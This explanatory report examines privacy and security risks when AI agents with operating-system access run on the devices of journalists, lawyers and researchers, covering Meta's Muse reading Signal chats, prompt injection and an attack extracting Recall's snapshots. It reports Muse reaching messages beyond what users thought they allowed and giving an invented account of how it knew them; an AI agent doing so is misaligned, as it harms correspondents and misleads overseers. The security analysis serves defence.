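# Security risks from AI agents with operating-system access on professionals' devices

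## What an operating-system-level agent is and what it can reach

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works step by step towards the user's goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. An agent is operating-system-level (OS-level) when it can read or control other apps on a phone or computer, either because the operating system's maker built it in or because the user has granted it broad permissions. Such an agent can find a hotel booking in an old email, compare it with the calendar and write to the hotel, but to do so it has to read the user's email and calendar.

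For most people this is a convenience that involves some loss of privacy. Lawyers, journalists, doctors and academics are in a more difficult position because much of the information they hold concerns other people: a client's instructions, a patient's record, the name of a source who spoke on condition of anonymity. When they travel for research, they carry this material on devices that also hold their private mail, their photos and, increasingly, an agent.

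### How an operating system keeps apps apart

An operating system such as iOS, Android, macOS or Windows controls what apps can access on a device. To open a file or use the camera, an app must send a request to the operating system, which checks whether the app is allowed to do so. Phones enforce this rule strictly. Each app has its own storage area, which other apps cannot open. Resources that several apps might use, such as contacts, photos and the calendar, are protected by permissions, which are access rights that the user usually grants in a dialog box. A messaging app can therefore read its own messages, but its request to read the calendar fails if it doesn't have permission.

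Signal, the encrypted messaging app, runs as an ordinary app and "can't access data in your calendar," its president, Meredith Whittaker, said at a United Nations summit on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI for Good*. Signal also depends on the operating system to keep other apps from reading its data. Its encryption protects a message between phones, but each phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and from then on only the operating system keeps other software from reading it.

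Laptops follow an older design that protected the user's account, so any program the user started could read any file the user could read. Windows still works largely this way for ordinary desktop programs, while macOS has added a second layer of checks on each program. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, describes two levels of macOS permissions. The narrower permissions each cover a single location, such as Desktop, Documents or Downloads. Full Disk Access covers all files on the computer, including backups and the data stored by Mail, Messages and Safari. A program cannot give itself Full Disk Access; the user has to grant it in the system settings.

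Apple offers that permission for software such as backup programs, which must read all files to copy them. A backup program follows fixed rules, but an agent with the same permission can open a document, interpret it, search for related ones and act on what it finds. The permission controls which files a program may open but doesn't limit what the program does with them afterwards. This gap mattered less when programs did only what their menus offered.

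### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program with a defined set of inputs, such as one that searches a mailbox or writes a file. Ordinary software, called the runtime, passes text to the AI model and runs the tools the model selects.

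If a researcher types "Tell my editor when the draft will be ready," the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The request reaches the runtime as an event. A timer or an incoming message can also be an event, so an agent may start work when nobody has asked it anything.
2. The runtime assembles the context window, meaning the text and images the model has before it when it chooses its next step. Into it go standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, earlier conversation, and relevant entries from agent memory, the store of what the agent has kept about the user and past tasks. The request goes in too.
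3. The model returns a tool call: search the mail for the editor's last message. It cannot open the mailbox itself. The runtime reads the call and runs the search.
4. The runtime adds the result, here the editor's email, to the context window.
5. The model now has more to go on and picks the next step. It may ask for the draft, to see how much is missing, and then for the calendar. Eventually it calls the tool that sends mail, in many products only after the user approves, and the loop ends.

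In this design, the list of messages begins with two entries, the instructions and the request, and each tool call adds two more, the call and its result. After the calls for the email, the draft and the calendar, the list has eight entries, and the runtime sends the whole list to the model again at the next step. If the file tool returned the complete draft, the list includes all of it, although the editor wanted only a date. If the model runs on a company's server, the draft has been sent to that server, even though the user may see only the message "I've told her Friday."

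Pirch and colleagues consider this difference between the working record and the visible answer a security issue in itself. They studied OpenClaw-style agents, which are open and extensible and run on people's own machines. Commercial products vary in the details. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), for instance, describe how Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears its context window limit. A summary shortens the list, but the model has already received the original messages.

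The editor's email also enters the same list as the researcher's instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Safety rules written in the context window don't reliably prevent this, because they are also text in the model's input, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override them.

### Built-in, installed and hosted agents

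Where an agent runs, and who let it in, determines most of what it can reach.

The maker of the operating system supplies a built-in agent. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as an assistant that draws on messages, emails and photos and can answer questions about whatever is on the screen. It also finds material in other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the system's search index. Android's counterpart is Gemini Intelligence. In Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Brooks (2026) promises that Gemini acts only on the user's command, stops when the task is complete and leaves the final confirmation to the user. In one of Google's examples, reported in Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*, the agent reads a class syllabus in Gmail and fills a shopping cart with the books. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle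 your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the feature that operates other apps as a beta for chores such as ordering rides and groceries, available on a handful of phones in two countries.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a different approach on Windows, in which each agent gets an account separate from the user's and a contained workspace to act in. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on, which enables it for every user of the machine. An agent in the workspace can get read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. This is narrower than access to the whole disk, but it would still include interviews saved in Documents, where most people would keep them.

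An installed agent comes from another company and works through permissions the user grants. OpenAI's ChatGPT app for the Mac gained a plugin in August 2026 that searches, drafts and sends messages through Apple's Messages app. Fortune (2026) reported that the user must install the plugin and grant Full Disk Access, control through AppleScript (Apple's language for automating apps) and the accessibility permission, which exists for assistive technology and lets a program read and operate other programs' interfaces. OpenAI says that turning on the plugin does not by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. A critic quoted by Fortune pointed out that the people who write to that user get no notice that a third party can read the thread, a problem that no setting on the Mac can fix.

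OpenClaw, released in November 2025, has the broadest reach of the installed agents discussed here. It can work with local files, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), email, calendars and web accounts, and it can extend itself with add-ons written by strangers. According to Shivam, its Windows installer offers three profiles, and even the most restrictive, Read-only, lets the agent see the screen.

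A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, a computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet are set up in broadly the same way. They reach mail, files and calendars through connectors, official links into one named app or account. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) notes that a professional's separate work phone no longer keeps private and work accounts apart if the same agent has access to both. Likewise, a hosted agent connected to a mail account can still reach it when the user leaves the laptop at home.

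The kinds overlap. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that Dots work on a cloud computer separate from the user's device unless the user chooses to connect the two. Muse can also run on a Mac. Meta says it reads Messages there only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, but Shivam reports that a technology journalist disputed how clear that consent was. A product can also move from one kind to another within months. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, began in January 2026 as a program on the user's Mac, and by July it could run its sessions remotely and keep working with the laptop closed.

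The table is current to the end of 2026, as far as the latest published descriptions show. The number of connectors for Duet comes from CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

| Product | Kind | What it can reach | Availability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siri AI | Built-in | Messages, email, photos, the screen; other apps that use Spotlight | Beta on recent Apple devices, English first; not initially on iPhone or iPad in the EU, nor in China | Apple |
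| Gemini Intelligence | Built-in | Selected Android apps, which it operates through the screen | App control on Pixel 10 models (US) and Galaxy S26 (US and Korea), adults only | Google |
| Windows agentic features | Built-in | Six user folders, apps installed for all users, connectors | Preview for registered testers, off by default | Microsoft |
| Muse | Hosted; also installed on Macs | Connected apps and a cloud browser; Messages on a Mac with two consents | US first, on iOS, Android and the web | Meta, Shivam |
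| Dots | Hosted; can connect to the user's device | More than 4,000 apps and a cloud browser | Through ChatGPT on desktop, web and mobile | The Indian Express |
| Claude Duet | Hosted | More than 6,000 connectors and a cloud browser | Waitlist for paying US subscribers, on iOS, Android and the web | CNA |
| OpenClaw | Installed | Files, commands, mail, calendars; screen, camera and browser by profile | Open-source software for the user's own machine | Pirch and colleagues, Shivam |

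The availability column will go out of date fastest. Google told developers in May that it planned to extend Gemini Intelligence to watches, cars, glasses and laptops by the end of the year. In June, Apple promised Siri AI to Apple Watch users in the EU, but it later listed the watch among the devices that would not have it there at first. Because of Apple's restrictions, a European journalist may have the agent on her Mac but not on her phone.

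### Why "root access" is the wrong description

The term "root" access has a precise meaning that mostly doesn't fit these products, though critics often say that agents need it. Computer Weekly's account of Whittaker's speech uses the term, which has spread because it is short and alarming.

Root is the most powerful administrator account on Unix-type systems, which include macOS and Linux and underlie Android and iOS. It is exempt from the ordinary checks on who may open which file, so a program running as root can normally read every user's files and change system software. Phone makers normally don't give root access to apps or owners.

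The agents in the table get their access in other ways. An installed agent usually runs under the user's own account with the permissions she granted. A built-in agent uses interfaces that the operating system's maker opens to its own software. A hosted agent holds logins or access tokens for accounts. Microsoft's stated principle for Windows is that an agent must never have more rights, including administrative rights, than the user who started it. On a Mac, ordinary file rights and permissions are separate checks. According to *Permissions*, part of the documentation for the small Mac program AiMessage, any attempt to open the Messages database without Full Disk Access fails, whatever the Unix file settings allow. A user can, however, give an agent like OpenClaw root access if she runs it with administrator rights and types her password when prompted.

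Whittaker's worry still applies. In the same speech, she also accurately described agents integrated at the level of the operating system and "granted permissions up into the application layer". An agent needs root to tamper with the system or read another user's account, but it can read this user's interviews with her own rights because they are in her own account. A hosted agent uses a connector to read mail that exists only on a server, and root on her laptop would not open that mail. The correction matters mainly for how a user can limit an agent's access, because she can withdraw permissions and connectors one at a time.

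### A researcher abroad

A researcher might travel to another country to interview people about a subject their government would rather they not discuss. Her phone and laptop would hold four things, each protected separately before she began using an agent.

- Interviews with sources to whom she promised anonymity, as recordings and transcripts on the laptop. Disk encryption protected them while the machine was off, and her login while it was on. She used code names and kept the list of real names in a separate file.
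- A Signal thread on the phone with one of those sources. Encryption covered the messages on the way, the phone's separation of apps kept other software out, and her passcode stopped anyone who picked the phone up.
- A draft report in the laptop's Documents folder. It had the same encryption and login as the interviews, and she decided who received a copy.
- Her lawyer's advice on what she may publish, in her mailbox. A password and a second login step guarded the account. The lawyer owed her secrecy, and legal privilege, the rule that shields certain communications from compelled disclosure, gave her grounds to refuse a demand for it.

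Much of this protection came from inconvenience. The code name, the real name and the phone number were in three different places, and connecting them took someone who could open all three and had the patience to read them. An agent is good at that kind of reading. With Full Disk Access on the laptop, it can open the transcripts, the list of names and the draft. An agent built into the phone may see the Signal thread while it is on the screen. A hosted agent connected to her mailbox can read the lawyer's advice without access to either device.

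This raises three questions for her and for anyone else who holds such material. The first is who can now reach it, including the agent's provider, an attacker who hijacks the agent, an official who takes the device, and the agent itself when it makes a mistake. The second is what can restrict them in the operating system, in the apps and in how she sets up her devices. The third is what the law requires of her and of the companies and authorities that may end up holding what she promised to keep secret.

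## How an agent reads what other apps hold

End-to-end encryption prevents anyone outside the conversation, including Signal, whose servers relay the messages, from reading the researcher's Signal thread. This protection ends when her phone decrypts a message. The app then passes the readable text to the operating system, which draws it on the screen, may show it in a notification and can make it available to screen readers. An agent that picks up the text at any of these points doesn't need a key. It doesn't need access to Signal's servers either, as Shivam points out in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*.

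Encryption is still worth having, because it defeats interception on the network, which could otherwise cover far more people at once.

An agent can read another app's data in five ways, which differ in how much data the agent receives and whether the other app can detect the access.

### Screen capture

The most general method is to take a screenshot. Text recognition then extracts the text, or the model reads the image directly. This works with almost any app, because an app has to display its contents to be useful. On a Mac, an installed agent needs the user's permission to record the screen. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can generally capture the screen without asking. A built-in agent has whatever access the operating system's maker gives it, within the settings the maker offers.

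A single screenshot contains little, but repeated screenshots build up a record of what was on the screen. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows 11 feature that keeps a searchable history of the screen, takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the recognised text in a database on the device, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). A message that Signal deletes after an hour may therefore remain in the database.

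Screen capture misses whatever isn't on the screen. The agent doesn't see the earlier part of a thread until somebody scrolls up, and a recorded interview appears only as a file name. Language can also limit what the agent reads. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 Siri AI did not yet support Chinese, and the feature that lets Gemini read the screen automatically worked only in English. These limits aren't reliable protection for someone who interviews people in Chinese, because they result from the order in which companies release languages and could change with any update.

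Whether the other app can detect an agent reading its screen depends on the device. Signal can detect a screenshot on an iPhone. On Android, it checks for an AI assistant trying to read the screen, because many manufacturers provide no reliable way to detect screenshot attempts once an app has disabled screenshots, Help Net Security explains. Signal now blocks capture on phones where it can, but it has no reliable block on the Mac. Signal explains in TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* that the Mac's protections against continuous screen recording don't apply to single screenshots.

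### The accessibility interface

Screen readers for blind people work from a description that each app supplies, which lists items such as a button labelled "Send", a text field, or a message and its words. The operating system gives this description to programs that have the accessibility permission, and also lets them press the buttons and type in the fields. An agent with this permission gets the text itself, without recognition errors. It can also open one conversation after another until it finds what it is looking for, whereas screen capture alone would show it only what somebody had already opened.

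An app may be able to detect that assistive software is running, but it usually can't distinguish an agent from a screen reader, so hiding text from one tends to hide it from the other. In 2025, for example, Signal warned that its block on Recall could interfere with screen readers. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, complains that agents now use settings made for disabled people as a "skeleton key".

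The quality of the description depends on the app's developer. The description of a scanned letter may include none of its text, and an app that draws its own controls may describe them badly. An agent with both permissions can fill these gaps with screenshots.

### Notifications

Android has a permission that lets an app read other apps' notifications. Smartwatch apps use it to show messages on the wrist. An agent with this permission typically receives the app's name, the sender and the text as soon as a message arrives, even if the phone's owner never opens the conversation.

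The app that sent the notification isn't told which other programs have read it, but it can include less information in it. Signal lets users hide the sender's name and the message text. The agent then learns only that a Signal message arrived and when, though a source may not want even that known.

Notifications don't contain old messages or the user's own replies, and a muted conversation may produce none. These limits protect the user less over time, because an agent that keeps what it reads will, after a few months, have much of what other people wrote in each conversation since it received the permission.

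### Files

An agent with access to the file system can read another app's stored data without opening the app. On a Mac, Apple's Messages keeps its conversations in a database file, so a program that can open this file can read years of messages at once, including old threads that nobody has reread. The program needs Full Disk Access to do this. Windows usually requires no extra permission to read another app's files, and phones mostly prevent it.

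A Mac program can also run in a sandbox, which limits the files, apps and networks it can reach. Apple requires sandboxing for every app in its Mac App Store. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who says that Meta's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's Mac apps are not in that store, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's do too much outside the sandbox to qualify.

An app gets no notice when an agent reads its data. The agent may be unable to read the app's files if they are encrypted and it can't access the key, and it won't find messages that the app has deleted or material that exists only on a server. Whittaker says that Signal's screenshot blocking does not prevent access through the file system.

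### Connectors and other declared interfaces

When an agent uses a connector, the developer of the other app or service decides which records to offer, and the user links the account, usually by signing in. The service can log, limit or refuse the agent's requests. Developers also choose what their apps add to the Spotlight index, which Siri AI uses.

The agent gets well-organized records, often covering a whole account. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* warns that an agent connected to a mailbox will be able to see any copy of an identity card, tax document or medical record the user has ever emailed to anyone.

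Connectors don't cover data that their developers left out, or apps that have no connector. Tests of Meta's Muse have shown that an agent can read Signal even when Signal isn't in its list of connected apps, though a user who checks that list will probably conclude that it cannot.

### The tests of Muse

On 18 November 2026, two months after Muse came out, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees reported unwanted behaviour by the agent. The full account is in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Many posts described errors, such as an unauthorised booking or bank balances of unknown origin, but one was about access.

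An employee who used Muse on her personal phone wrote that it had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps, and she didn't recall being asked for it. A colleague who had been similarly surprised explained that, on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to access push notifications.

Reuters described the post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers prompted Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

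On an Android phone, Muse bypassed Meta's own Connector tool and took the text from the phone's notifications, using the permission it had received during setup.

On an Apple laptop, Muse also bypassed the Connector tool, but in more steps. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* reports that Muse navigated to Signal, took screenshots of the chats, extracted the text and reproduced the messages inside its own app. It used the Mac's accessibility and screenshot tools, again with permissions from the initial setup. Apple has since restricted this use of the accessibility permission in a macOS update.

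The same requests failed on an iPhone, probably because iOS has traditionally offered no permission that lets one company's app read another's notifications or operate its screens, so users could not grant that access even by mistake.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases in the investigation "isolated incidents". He said that Muse needs to see and interact with people's computers to work on their behalf, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. He also said that the model had made up many of the messages that employees had taken for other people's data, and that Meta had already dealt with the problem.

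The Straits Times describes Muse retrieving the text of actual Signal messages in the tests. Roberts did not dispute this, and his defence was consent. Hallucination therefore doesn't explain the test results, though it might explain a stranger's bank balance.

The testers asked Muse to read the messages, while the employee had asked for nothing. The tests confirmed that Muse could read Signal without a connector, but they did not measure how often it does so unprompted. The only evidence on that is the employees' own accounts, and their versions of Muse may differ from a customer's. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* reports that Meta told Ars Technica its staff have versions the public doesn't. Still, an agent that can fetch a message on request has the access it would need to fetch one unasked, so the access matters more than the frequency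 to anyone with a source to protect.

### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

An earlier case is less clear. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, had installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. In September he was texting his podcast co-host about the new iPhones in Apple's Messages when Muse sent him a notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column, offered to research it, and mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages and calendar, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

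Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse answered that it had seen only notification previews and had not read his message history. Aten then found that the Mac app's message syncing was on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database. A row number is not a count of messages, and Aten said he didn't know how many messages it represented. But seeing notifications would not require going through database rows, so his finding suggests that the app read the database file, which requires Full Disk Access. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten had not granted that either.

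Meta executive David Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten must have turned it on. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, formally denied Aten's account and said the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without the user's consent.

Manton Reece develops a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), he describes adding code to the app that tried to open the Messages database on his own computer. macOS blocked it because the app did not have Full Disk Access. He then considered whether Muse might have controlled another program that did have this permission, such as Terminal, the Mac's app for typed commands. When he built a prototype of that, macOS displayed a dialog box asking him to confirm, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

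This makes it more likely that Muse had the permission and Aten didn't realise it than that Muse got around macOS, but it isn't proof. Reece tested his own Mac, whose settings differed from Aten's by weeks or months of changes, and he says it is very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. A flaw that his two attempts missed would also fit the facts, as would a setup screen that made it easy to agree without noticing. Aten told Singleton that even if he had clicked something unknowingly, a system that surprises its users in this way is badly designed.

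Reece accepts that Muse made up its explanation about the notifications. An agent's answer to "How did you know that?" is generated text like any other and may have no connection with what the software did. The permissions listed in the Mac's system settings are better evidence, so the researcher should look there first.

### Does this break the barrier between app and operating system?

Whittaker sees such cases as symptoms of a larger change. She compares the separation between apps and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain. She told Bloomberg (2026) in January that an agent needs data from many apps to be useful and collects that data in its context window. An attacker who takes over the agent can then read the messages there without breaking the encryption. According to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker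 says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, she holds that agents with such broad access are structurally incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

In her post of 20 November, Whittaker also argues that Apple, Google and Microsoft decide what protection an app can offer, because they make the systems on which nearly all apps run. Signal can publish its code and let outsiders check its encryption, but it can't stop the operating system from passing on what the app displays. Nor can it easily find out what happens to the data. Whittaker writes that the documentation for Android and iOS was so poor that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of both systems. She wants any developer to have a documented way to block AI access to an app, including its screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces. Confidential computing, which processes data in protected server hardware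 meant to keep out even the server's operator, does not satisfy her because the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee.

Meta replies that users grant each permission and that an agent has to see a computer to work on it. Google replies that people must deliberately give an app access to their Android notifications. There are other arguments for allowing this access. The messages on a phone are there for its owner to read, and she may want software to read them to her. Blind people have depended on such software for decades. If apps can shut agents out, Signal could use that to protect sources, but a shop could also use it to keep its customers from comparing prices. Amazon has already banned Muse from shopping on its site, and it is suing Perplexity, another maker of shopping agents, over what it describes as privacy vulnerabilities.

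The Muse findings support part of this defence. In the Reuters tests, Muse read Signal through permissions it had received at setup, and it failed on the iPhone, where the operating system offered no such permission. Reece's experiment points the same way. The operating systems enforced the rules they had, and Muse didn't "break the barrier" in any test, if that means forcing its way past the system's checks.

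The findings give much less support to the claim that users had agreed. An Android user who allows access to notifications makes a single decision that covers her bank, her calendar and messages from her sister. She makes it during setup, when she has little idea what the agent will do with the access. Muse also offers her a list of connectors, and Meta tells users that they have full control over which apps they connect, so she has good reason to think that leaving Signal unconnected limits what Muse can read. In the tests it made no difference. She has granted the permission, but it is hard to say that she has agreed to let Muse read Signal.

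People also misjudge permissions when the question is much narrower. Engadget reports that Matt Robb, a YouTuber who reviews technology for a living, asked Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace and accused it of giving out his home address without permission. He later found that he had permitted it himself by choosing "allow always" instead of "allow one time".

The argument that an agent has to see the computer explains why Meta's Muse would look at a window while carrying out a task in it, but not why it should read a message from somebody's sister when there is no task. Muse also runs on iPhones, where it couldn't read Signal at all. It can presumably do less there, but the product evidently doesn't depend on reading every app.

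Whittaker's argument also has a gap, because Muse is an installed agent and her post is mainly about built-in ones. The tests don't show how much of a Signal chat Siri AI or Gemini takes in. The public evidence on that is Signal's own account of its investigations, and her post refers to agents "potentially capturing" the data. Her argument about control is stronger. The user can refuse Muse a permission, and Signal can trim its notifications. But if the watch and the agent's model belong to the same app, the user, Signal and the message's sender all have no way to tell an Android phone to let notifications go to the watch but not to the model.

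### The other end of the conversation

Every message in a conversation exists on at least two devices, and the permissions on one have no effect on the other. In the case that led to the Reuters tests, Muse read a message from the employee's sister, who may never have heard of the agent. The agent on Aten's Mac used what his co-host and his editor had written to him. None of the three senders got a prompt asking for permission.

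If the researcher's phone blocks screen capture but her source has turned the block off, an assistant on the source's phone can still read what she writes, as Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out. Disappearing messages don't fully solve this, because the timer deletes Signal's copy but not the text that an agent has already taken from a notification. She can't check any of this from her end, because Signal can show her that the encryption keys match but not what else runs on the source's phone.

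The risk is greater in group chats. Suppose that each of the ten other people in a chat has an independent 10 per cent chance of using an agent that reads incoming messages. The probability that none of them does is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the probability that at least one person's agent reads the chat is about 65 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how a chat of this size can be likely to be exposed even when few people use such agents.

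At least one regulator has already acted on data collected this way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission got X to stop training AI on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected from users, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. Stopping the training doesn't prevent the agent from reading such information, which in the article's example is a holiday photo sent to a friend who has the agent connected.

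The researcher therefore needs to ask her sources what runs on their phones before they write anything that could identify them, and accept that they may not know. They could reasonably ask her the same question, because a source who has no agent, hides all notifications and deletes messages daily is still exposed if the researcher's laptop has Signal open and runs an agent with the accessibility permission.

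## What the agent stores and where the data go

Suppose the researcher opens one page of an interview transcript on her laptop. In it, a source identified only by a code name says he works at the port authority and can talk again on Thursday evening. She asks her agent to add the call to her calendar, and a week later she deletes the transcript. By then, the page or the relevant part of it may exist in six other places, depending on the product and its settings.

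| Copy | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Does deleting the transcript remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | The whole page and her request | The agent's runtime; the provider too, if the model runs on its server | Usually until the task ends, but many products save the conversation | No |
| Local index | The page's text, sometimes a picture of it | The user, and programs with enough access to her account | Days to years | Sometimes |
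| Agent memory | A short note: "port authority, free Thursday evening" | The user and the agent; the provider too, if the agent is hosted | Until someone deletes the note or the agent replaces it | No |
| Action log | The file search, the calendar entry, any approval she gave | The user; the provider too, if the agent is hosted | Depends on the product | No |
| Provider's server | The request, the answer and often the page | The provider's systems, and its staff where the terms allow | Depends on the provider's terms | No |
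| Backup | Whichever of these copies the disk held that day | Anyone with the backup and its password | Often months or years | Not until the backup software discards the old version |

Deleting a file may or may not remove its contents from a local index, depending on how the software builds the index. A file index such as Spotlight normally drops the entry when the file is deleted, but an index made from screenshots keeps its pictures of the document.

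The note in the agent's memory is the shortest copy but could do the most damage. If the agent read the separate list of real names for an earlier task, its notes may connect the code name, the man and his employer, details the researcher had kept apart. Hosted agents also copy data held in other accounts. Arnold & Porter note that connecting a work calendar can put the substance of meeting invitations into the agent's memory, and that a morning briefing is a new document, separate from the calendars it draws on.

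Claude Duet asks for the user's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes information. This protects her against an agent that acts too freely, but according to the law firm, each approval also creates a record of what she was told, what she authorised and when. A court may order the provider to keep such records past its usual deletion date.

### How Recall stores the screen

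Microsoft's Recall is the best-documented local index, partly because its first version was so bad.

Recall stores its screenshots, which Microsoft calls snapshots, in a timeline with the text they contain. It also fills a vector database, which represents content as lists of numbers so that a search can match meaning as well as exact words. A search for "lost his job" could find a page that says "dismissed". Clubic's *Windows 11 : l’ultracontroversée Recall de nouveau épinglée par un chercheur en sécurité* also lists window titles, app names, file paths and web addresses among the stored data. A file path alone can reveal who a source is if the researcher names her folders after her sources.

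According to the November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall saved a snapshot every five seconds if the screen had changed since the last one. An eight-hour day would therefore produce at most 5,760 snapshots, or 2,880 if the screen changed in only half of those intervals. The current version gives no figure, only the word "periodically".

Recall keeps snapshots indefinitely, space permitting, unless the user sets a limit of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*. Without a limit, it deletes the oldest snapshots when it runs out of its allotted space, which by default is 25 GB on a 256 GB laptop, 75 GB on a 512 GB laptop and 150 GB on a laptop with 1 TB or more. How long a snapshot lasts therefore depends on how much the user works on the computer. If each snapshot took 200 kilobytes (an invented figure), a full working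 day would need about 1.15 GB, and 75 GB would last about 65 working days, or three months. With half as much use, snapshots would last six months.

She can delete snapshots from a given period or all snapshots that show a given app or website. To do this, she has to remember that the page was on the screen and which program it was in.

### The redesign

In the version that Microsoft announced in May 2024, Recall stored the recognised text in an ordinary database file. In a test with an off-the-shelf infostealer, a program that collects data from a computer and sends it to a criminal, Microsoft's own security software detected the program but reacted too late. Commenting on the test, Willison (2024) warned that malware could target a single file containing huge amounts of valuable information. That June, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted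 the data, and Microsoft put the launch on hold.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a different design that September, and the feature reached the public in April 2025. Recall is now off by default, and users can remove it from Windows. Windows encrypts the snapshots and the database. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the encryption keys, and only code in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor keeps separate from the rest of Windows, can use them. Users have to identify themselves by face or fingerprint to open Recall.

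Recall is absent by default on laptops that an employer manages. An administrator can make it available but can't start the snapshots or look at them. Academics and freelance journalists who travel with their own laptops decide on their own whether to use it.

Recall has a filter, on by default, that is supposed to skip screens with sensitive information. When Tom's Hardware tried it in December 2024, Recall still captured credit card and Social Security numbers, and the filter worked only on two shopping sites. Microsoft may have improved it since. Even a perfect filter of this kind would miss a sentence about a man at the port authority, because it detects only information with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. Users can also exclude apps and websites, but Microsoft warns that parts of an excluded website can still appear in a snapshot, for example in the browser's history.

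### The 2026 tests

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026 with a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It targets AIXHost.exe, the program that displays the timeline. AIXHost.exe has to receive the snapshots in readable form, and it runs outside the enclave. Hagenah did not attack the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The attack has four steps.

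1. The attacker's program starts under the user's own account. It needs no administrator rights.
2. It inserts its own code into AIXHost.exe, which has no sandbox and does not check what code it runs.
3. It waits until the user opens Recall and identifies herself. It can also open Recall and hope that she responds to the prompt.
4. It requests the data through the same interfaces that the timeline uses, and receives the decrypted snapshots, the recognised text and the details stored with them.

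Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that, without any identification, the tool can take the most recent snapshots and some data about the database, and can delete the whole store. Someone who had stolen the history could therefore also destroy it, which would make an investigation harder.

Hagenah reported the attack through AIXHost.exe to Microsoft on 6 March. On 3 April the company closed the case as "not a vulnerability". It told Ars Technica that the access he had shown was consistent with the intended protections, and that a timeout and a limit on repeated queries reduced the damage.

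Microsoft's position has some merit, because malware on the researcher's Windows laptop could copy the transcript from her Documents folder without touching Recall. But Recall would also give it pages she has deleted, web pages she never saved and messages from apps that encrypt their own files. Microsoft had also claimed that the new design restricts "latent malware trying to ride along with a user authentication", a phrase that fairly describes what Hagenah's tool does.

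The redesign helps most when the attacker isn't running code in her account. In 2025, Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, listed shared devices and infected devices among Recall's risks. The new version largely removes the risk from shared devices, because another user of the same laptop can't access the keys, but it does much less to protect infected devices. GeekWire reports that criminals have already written malware that copies Recall's screenshots and sends them to a remote server.

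According to the same article, fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, so most Windows users don't have this problem yet. Microsoft may also be moving away from constant capture. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* described a test app, Context Vault, which stores only what the user adds by hand, so a source's message would enter the index only if the user put it there.

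### Why a disappearing message can survive

Signal's timer can delete only Signal's own copies of a message. Signal has no access to Recall's database, so a snapshot of the message stays there after the timer runs out.

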